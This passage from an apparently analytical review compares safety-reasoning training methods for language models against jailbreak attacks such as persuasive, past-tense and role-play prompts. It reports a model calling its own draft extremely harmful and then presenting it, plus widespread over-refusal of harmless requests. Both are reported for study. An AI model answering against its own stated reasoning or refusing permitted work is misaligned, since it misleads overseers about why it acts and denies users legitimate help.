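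The paper does not state whether the attacker had a chance to adapt to the added sentence. It also reports no test of the sentence on harmless fiction and role-play, where a warning about virtual situations seems most likely to cause over-refusal.

### SRG against defences that act on activations

To compare SRG with RR and LAT, Wang and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model that both defences started from. They used the published RR and LAT models, and later trained RR themselves to combine it with SRG.

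| Test set | Instruct model alone | SRG | LAT | RR | RR, as reproduced | SRG plus RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Jailbreak Chat | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| SelfCipher | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Past tense | 21.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 | 3.0 |
| Persuasive attack | 32.0 | 26.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |

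On the persuasive attack, SRG is clearly weaker than RR and LAT, and it improves on the instruct model by only three prompts out of 50. But its gain on past-tense requests is substantial.

Without any added defence, Meta's instruct model gives unsafe answers to 2% of the Jailbreak Chat prompts and none of the SelfCipher ones. That is about as good as SRG achieves from a base model, and far better than the refusal-trained 8B model's 45.5% and 58%. The instruct model is from the slightly older Llama-3 family, so the comparison isn't exact. But SRG's largest gains are over the paper's refusal training, which is evidently a much weaker baseline than the safety training that a large developer gives a released model.

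Combining SRG with Wang and colleagues' reproduction of RR lowered the persuasive attack's success rate from 12% to 8%, a difference of two prompts. The drop on past-tense requests, from 13% to 3%, is better evidence that the methods complement each other. The combination still did not beat the published RR model, which scored 4% and 2% on the same two attacks. The reproduction was considerably weaker than the published model, and Wang and colleagues didn't apply SRG to the published one.

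### Helpfulness and over-refusal

Wang and colleagues tested general ability on two coding benchmarks, two in mathematics and one in the use of software tools. With the large dataset, SRG did slightly better than refusal training. The simple average of the five scores is 51.6% against 49.0% for the 8B model, and 75.8% against 72.7% for the 70B model. (These averages are calculated from the individual scores, because the ones printed in the paper don't quite match them.)

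With the small dataset, SRG's lead at 8B is much larger, 45.0% against 34.1%, but it comes entirely from mathematics. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, the refusal-trained model scored 8.3% and the SRG model 66.9%. The refusal-trained model had probably learned to answer without working through the problem, since training on the large dataset raised its score to 63.1%. The SRG model did worse in coding and tool use, scoring 43.6% against 54.4% on the tool benchmark. Overall, the results suggest that SRG does not damage general ability when there is enough training data. However, the model has to write out its reasoning before every answer, which takes extra computation that the paper doesn't measure.

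XSTest, which includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, was used to measure over-refusal. Higher scores are better. SRG scored 92%, Llama-3-8B-Instruct 95%, GPT-4o 88% and LAT 80%, so LAT, which strongly resists attacks, also tends to refuse too much. RR scored 99%, but its training data included XSTest.

SRG's score is good, but the comparison does not include a refusal-trained model. The paper also labels its own entry "8B-SRG", the name it uses elsewhere for the student built on a base model, so the drop from 95% to 92% may not be a before-and-after comparison. Finally, XSTest does not present harmless requests in the disguises used for the attacks, so a model that refused every elaborate role-play prompt would do well on both Jailbreak Chat and XSTest.

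### Elicited from the student or learned from the teacher?

SRG's improvements could come from knowledge the student already had or from GPT-4o's explanations in the training data. The most direct evidence comes from experiments with other teachers. Wang and colleagues kept Llama-3.1-8B as the student but replaced GPT-4o with two open models to write the reasoning, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B. They tried each teacher with the usual guidelines and with the extra set of ten dimensions.

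| Teacher and guidelines | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreak Chat | SelfCipher | Past tense | Persuasive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, usual | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o, extra | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 12.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, usual | 2.5 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 43.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, extra | 0.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 32.0 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B, usual | 18.0 | 37.0 | 26.5 | 64.0 | 80.0 |
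| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B, extra | 2.0 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 34.0 | 42.0 |

The results depended heavily on the choice of teacher and the content of its reasoning. With DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B as the teacher and the usual guidelines, the student failed on 18% of plainly worded harmful requests, about five times the rate after ordinary refusal training. It also did worse than the refusal-trained model on past-tense requests. The student began with the same latent knowledge in every row of the table, so training it to reason was not enough to make it use that knowledge.

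This favours transfer from the teacher, but it isn't conclusive, because a teacher can pass on a procedure as well as facts and judgements about harm. If DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B followed the guidelines less carefully, for instance by giving generous safety scores, its student would have learned a worse procedure. The paper also doesn't report how many of each teacher's examples passed the filter.

With the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B, the extra guidelines cut the failure rate on plain requests from 18% to 2%. The teacher was evidently already able to write much better safety reasoning, and the more specific instructions elicited it. The student may still have learned from the improved text.

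For GPT-4o, the benefit of the extra guidelines is less certain. The rate on the persuasive attack fell from 44% to 30%, or from 22 prompts to 15. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed that the usual error bars are too narrow for small test sets, and recommended alternatives such as the Wilson interval. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 31% to 58% for the usual guidelines and 19% to 44% for the extra ones, and chance could explain the difference. Both models faced the same prompts, so results for each prompt would help show whether it does. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if seven prompts went from unsafe to safe and none went the other way, but the paper reports only totals.

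The pattern across teachers is more convincing than that single comparison, because the rate fell in 13 of the 15 pairs in the table, stayed at zero in one and rose by a single prompt in the other. On the persuasive attack, SRG led to 22 unsafe answers and refusal training to 46, a difference that is also far too large to be due to chance.

Better evidence for elicitation comes from experiments without a teacher. *R1-ACT* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning models that often comply with harmful requests. When asked directly, these models could tell harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as ordinary safety-trained models. When the researchers instructed the 8B version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill to decide whether a request was harmful before responding, its average compliance with harmful requests fell from 82.7% to 51.0% without any training. The model must already have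 had some of the relevant knowledge, although it still complied about half the time. The experiment did not check whether the instruction also made the model refuse harmless requests.

SRG has not been tested with a student trained on its own safety reasoning, but Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *ThinkSafe*. They told a model that a prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, then had it write out its reasoning and answer. They filtered the results with Llama-Guard-3 and trained the same model on them with the instruction removed. Their main measure, where lower is better, averages the harmful-response rates on three benchmarks with the over-refusal rate on XSTest. For Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe training reduced it from 19.6% to 4.5%, while training on the teacher-written STAR-1 data reduced it only to 15.4%.

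Self-written reasoning did not always give the best result. On the 8B DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, it lowered the figure from 39.1% to 19.1%, while STAR-1 lowered it to 13.6%. The instruction also reveals that the request is harmful, so the model only has to explain why. But after training, the model had to recognize harmful requests without that help, and it did so much more often than before.

Given these results, elicitation could plausibly explain part of SRG's effect, at least in models with earlier safety training. Lee and colleagues caution that their method relies on knowledge from such training and may not work on base models, which Wang and colleagues used for most of their experiments. In those models, GPT-4o's explanations may have supplied much of what Wang and colleagues attribute to pretraining.

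## Later tests of whether reasoning before answering makes models safer

Other groups were training models on safety reasoning within two months of the first version of the SRG paper. Their experiments mostly confirm that this training lowers attack success rates. But a detailed study from June 2026 found that the written reasoning rarely determines the answer.

### Reasoning from a teacher and from the model itself

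*STAR-1* started with roughly 41,000 policy-based examples. GPT-4o scored each one for safety, use of the right policy and soundness of reasoning, and the team kept only the 2,368 with full marks on all three. It then cut these to 1,000, balanced across harm categories and sources, and used them to fine-tune five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models' average share of safe answers on four benchmarks rose from 54% to 94%. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised requests, the gain was 35 points. Scores in maths, coding and general knowledge fell by about one point.

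The team also trained some models on the same examples with the reasoning deleted. The table gives the average percentage of safe answers.

| Model | Before training | Trained with reasoning | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 54.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 79.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 81.6 | 94.1 | 94.9 |
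| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 80.7 | 93.8 | 97.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.0 | 91.4 | 97.7 |

In *STAR-1*, training on reasoning helped models that already reasoned before answering, but ordinary instruct models did better when trained on short refusals alone, which is the opposite of what SRG found. All 1,000 training requests are harmful, so a model trained only on the refusals may have learned to refuse nearly everything, and this comparison includes no test of over-refusal. SRG also started mainly from base models, which *STAR-1* did not try.

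*Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses no teacher model. Its method, SGASA, gives a model a few labelled examples of one kind of jailbreak, along with harmless prompts that look similar. The model generates more examples and writes a guideline for telling the two apart. The model then tests the guideline, rewrites it four times based on the harmful prompts it missed and the harmless ones it refused, and keeps the version it scores highest.

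In the 2026 revision of the paper, Qwen3-8B gave safe answers to 48.6% of harmful WildJailbreak prompts without help and 95.7% with its own guideline in the prompt. It still answered 96% of the harmless prompts that resembled them. With OpenAI's published usage policies in place of the guideline, it gave safe answers to only 83.6% of the harmful prompts. This somewhat supports using guidelines over a policy organized by category, though SGASA's guideline had the advantage of being written from examples in the same dataset.

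The researchers then trained the model on 400 of its own guided answers, with the guideline removed. Safe answers reached 90.0% on WildJailbreak and rose from 6.7% to 77.8% on a different set of jailbreaks that was not used in training, so the model had learned more than how to handle one disguise. Since no stronger model supplied the reasoning, this is further evidence for elicitation, at least in a model with earlier safety training. Attacks tailored to the trained models still succeeded on 28% to 65% of requests.

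The training also made the 8B model refuse more harmless prompts. The share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts it answered fell from 96.7% to 83.3%, but its score on XSTest, the usual test for over-refusal, fell only from 97.2% to 95.6%. SRG's over-refusal was measured only on XSTest, so SRG may have caused a similar increase in refusals that its score doesn't show.

### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

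A model trained with one version of SRG wrote that its own draft was extremely harmful, then presented it anyway. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) found the same mismatch between reasoning and answer in models they had trained on safety reasoning. In about 15% of failures, the models gave an unsafe answer after sound reasoning or a safe answer after faulty reasoning.

Their remedy, AW-DPO, modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. A judge model rates the harmfulness of the reasoning T and the answer y separately. If the two outputs in a pair differ by d_T in the harmfulness of their reasoning and by d_y in that of their answers, the training loss is

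$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{d_T}{d_T+d_y}\,\mathcal{L}_T+\frac{d_y}{d_T+d_y}\,\mathcal{L}_y$$

where the two losses on the right are the ordinary DPO losses for each part. If both outputs reason equally well but one gives a much worse answer, nearly all the weight falls on the answer. The table shows average attack success rates, in percent, for models that started from base versions.

| Base model | Direct refusals | Safety reasoning | Plain DPO | AW-DPO |
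|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.0 | 7.6 | 9.1 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.3 | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.2 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 0.9 |

The first two columns of results come closest to an outside replication of SRG's main comparison, and they agree with it. As in SRG's results, reasoning was weaker on persuasive prompts, where it did slightly worse than direct refusals for both Llama-3 models (4.0% against 3.0% for the 8B one). The separate weights clearly help Llama-2 and Mistral, but plain DPO had already removed most of the failures on the Llama-3 models. The paper's list of baselines pairs plain DPO with direct refusals, and if the table does the same, a model with no safety reasoning came within half a point of AW-DPO on both Llama-3 models.

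In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (April 2026), Pathmanathan and Huang followed the deliberative alignment recipe with seven open reasoning models as teachers and six instruct models as students. A larger or safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. The training did lower the success rate of PAIR, the attack that revises its own prompts, from 68% to 18% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 88% to 68% on a 1B Llama model.

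The student models still gave some unsafe answers, often after reasoning in the style they had learned. But when the researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt, many of the prompts that had drawn an unsafe answer on a single try got a safe one more than half the time. This is much stronger evidence that the models can refuse, but do so unreliably, than the one safe answer in N samples that Wang, Qin and colleagues required.

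Pathmanathan and Huang trace the unsafe answers to the student as it was before this training. They ran each answer through the student from before and after training and compared the activations at the last token. These were more similar between the two versions for unsafe answers than for safe ones. The next-token probabilities showed the same pattern, though less clearly. Picking whichever of eight answers showed the least similarity between the two versions cut attack success rates by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, compared with generating a single answer from the trained student.

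The explanation is plausible, but the similarity may have a simpler cause. The training examples for harmful requests end in refusals, so a refusal will resemble the new training and a compliant answer will resemble the old model, regardless of what led to either. The selection may therefore just favour refusals. The researchers measured its side effects with maths and general-knowledge questions, which can't measure over-refusal.

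In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (November 2026) added the reinforcement learning that SRG lacks. Their method rewards a model for assessing the request's safety in its reasoning, keeping harmful content out of both reasoning and answer, keeping the two consistent, and giving a useful answer. They call these rewards verifiable, but the checking is looser than in maths because GPT-4o grades each output, mostly against notes that another language model wrote for that prompt.

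With SAVeR², the 7B DeepSeek-R1-Distill model's rate of safe answers on WildJailbreak rose from 53.2% to 98.4%. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward for a safe response did about as well, at 99.2%. The four rewards in SAVeR² improved the model's safety reasoning, which can evidently remain poor even when a model learns to refuse very reliably. On a benchmark that grades the reasoning separately, the model passed 77.9% of the time with SAVeR² and 27.3% with the single reward, although both versions gave a safe final answer about 99% of the time.

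Over-refusal remained a problem here too. The original model refused 4.7% of harmless prompts on three tests, and SAVeR² raised the rate to 47.7%. Adding training examples of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones lowered the rate to 22.3%, while the average safety score fell only from 99.0% to 96.1%.

### How early the outcome is settled

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) asked whether reasoning models use their reasoning at all to decide about safety. They tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on 2,500 harmful prompts, mostly jailbreaks, and several thousand harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. They used a vote of four classifiers to determine whether each final answer was a refusal.

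Their first test was a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict whether a model would eventually refuse, using only the model's activations at the first token of its reasoning. The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher refusal score to a randomly chosen refused prompt than to a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only the first word of the reasoning did little better than chance.

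This shows that the outcome is predictable, but not that the model has already decided. By the first reasoning token, the model has processed the whole prompt, so the probe may be detecting a topic or style that makes refusal likely once the model has reasoned about the prompt. A classifier trained on the prompt text would show how much of the signal comes from such features, but the text-only comparison uses only the first reasoning token.

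The second test fixed the start of the reasoning. For each prompt, Ri and colleagues sampled eight pieces of reasoning, cut each off after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its length, and generated eight final answers from every cut. They measured disagreement among the eight answers as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that are refusals. This is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly, and it would average 0.875 if a coin flip decided each answer. The average was already below 0.2 at the 20% cut, and it fell further with later cuts.

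Ri and colleagues conclude that later reasoning rarely changes the outcome. That conclusion depends on whether the model had to answer straight after each cut in its reasoning. They treat a cut at 0% as the model with thinking switched off, which suggests that it did. If so, agreement among the eight answers shows that the model had a settled answer at that point, but the rest of the reasoning could still have changed it.

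A third test deals with this better. Three frontier models labelled each sentence of the reasoning as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of the samples contained at least one change of direction. The researchers generated 100 answers from the reasoning up to just before each change and 100 from the reasoning after it. For 71% to 92% of the changes, depending on the model, the refusal rate did not move significantly. About three quarters took place when at least 95% of the answers already went the same way. The changes that had an effect nearly always moved the answers in the direction the reasoning had turned, so the reasoning occasionally affects the answer.

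They also compared each model with thinking on and off, using 32 answers per prompt in each mode. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where it changed, thinking made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more harmful and harmless prompts and made the other three models comply with more of both, so no model improved on both kinds. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, got a similar result in November with four sizes of Qwen3. Thinking raised the rate of unsafe answers at every size (from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7B, for example), although the small rise at 8B was not statistically significant.

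Ri and colleagues also tested six training-based defences, but not SRG. Three of the six were mentioned above: *STAR-1*, In and colleagues' R1-ACT and Lee and colleagues' ThinkSafe. Of the others, SafeKey adds training objectives that encourage a key sentence about safety, while STAIR and RAPO train on preferences between different pieces of safety reasoning. Over-refusal rose in 21 of the 24 combinations of defence and model. The table shows percentages for two of the four models, and lower is better throughout.

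| Training | Qwen3-8B, attack success | Qwen3-8B, over-refusal | GPT-OSS-20B, attack success | GPT-OSS-20B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.9 | 6.0 | 26.5 | 44.9 |
| STAR-1 | 41.0 | 45.5 | 71.7 | 14.8 |
| SafeKey | 56.3 | 28.0 | 71.0 | 19.4 |
| R1-ACT | 57.0 | 37.8 | 54.6 | 46.7 |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9 | 44.6 | 18.8 | 52.3 |
| RAPO | 34.7 | 35.0 | 44.0 | 67.5 |
| STAIR | 53.8 | 45.3 | 26.4 | 68.6 |

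Ri and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly trade one error for the other, which is slightly too harsh for Qwen3-8B. If a model refused at random, its two error rates would add up to 100. Qwen3-8B's total starts at 92.9, and ThinkSafe and RAPO lower it to 75.5 and 69.7, so they did teach the model something about which requests to refuse. For GPT-OSS-20B, whose total starts at 71.4, ThinkSafe barely changes the total and the other five methods raise it.

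All this is more of a problem for the explanation of why SRG works than for the method itself. Training on reasoning may improve the model's first judgement of a request, even if the reasoning it then writes has little effect on its answer. Hu and colleagues report some evidence for this, as their trained models stayed safe when prompted to skip the reasoning. But if SRG works this way, the model does not reach a refusal by deliberating, and it is misleading to say that the written reasoning "uses" the model's latent knowledge.

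SRG could still be an exception. Its final check comes at the end of the reasoning and seemed to stop many role-play attacks. But the evidence comes from separately trained models, so the training may also have changed their first judgement. Generating answers from just before and just after the check in a single SRG model would separate the two effects. Of the defences Ri and colleagues tested, the most similar to SRG are STAR-1 and SafeKey, which also train on reasoning from outside the model. Both made the outcome harder to predict from the first token, lowering the AUROC by 0.11, and left the number of influential changes of direction about the same.

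### OpenAI's practice in late 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and credited "new robustness safety training techniques". The phrase is too general to show whether OpenAI still uses deliberative alignment.

The company has been clearer about its written principles. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the Model Spec as its formal framework for model behaviour. In October 2026, it reorganized the Model Spec around five values and removed much of the detailed style guidance, as explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgement when instructions don't cover a situation, and it is exploring training methods to teach models why the principles matter. This is a step towards Wang, Qin and colleagues' view that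 a model needs more than a prescribed response for each category, although OpenAI still sets firm boundaries that the model's judgement can't override.
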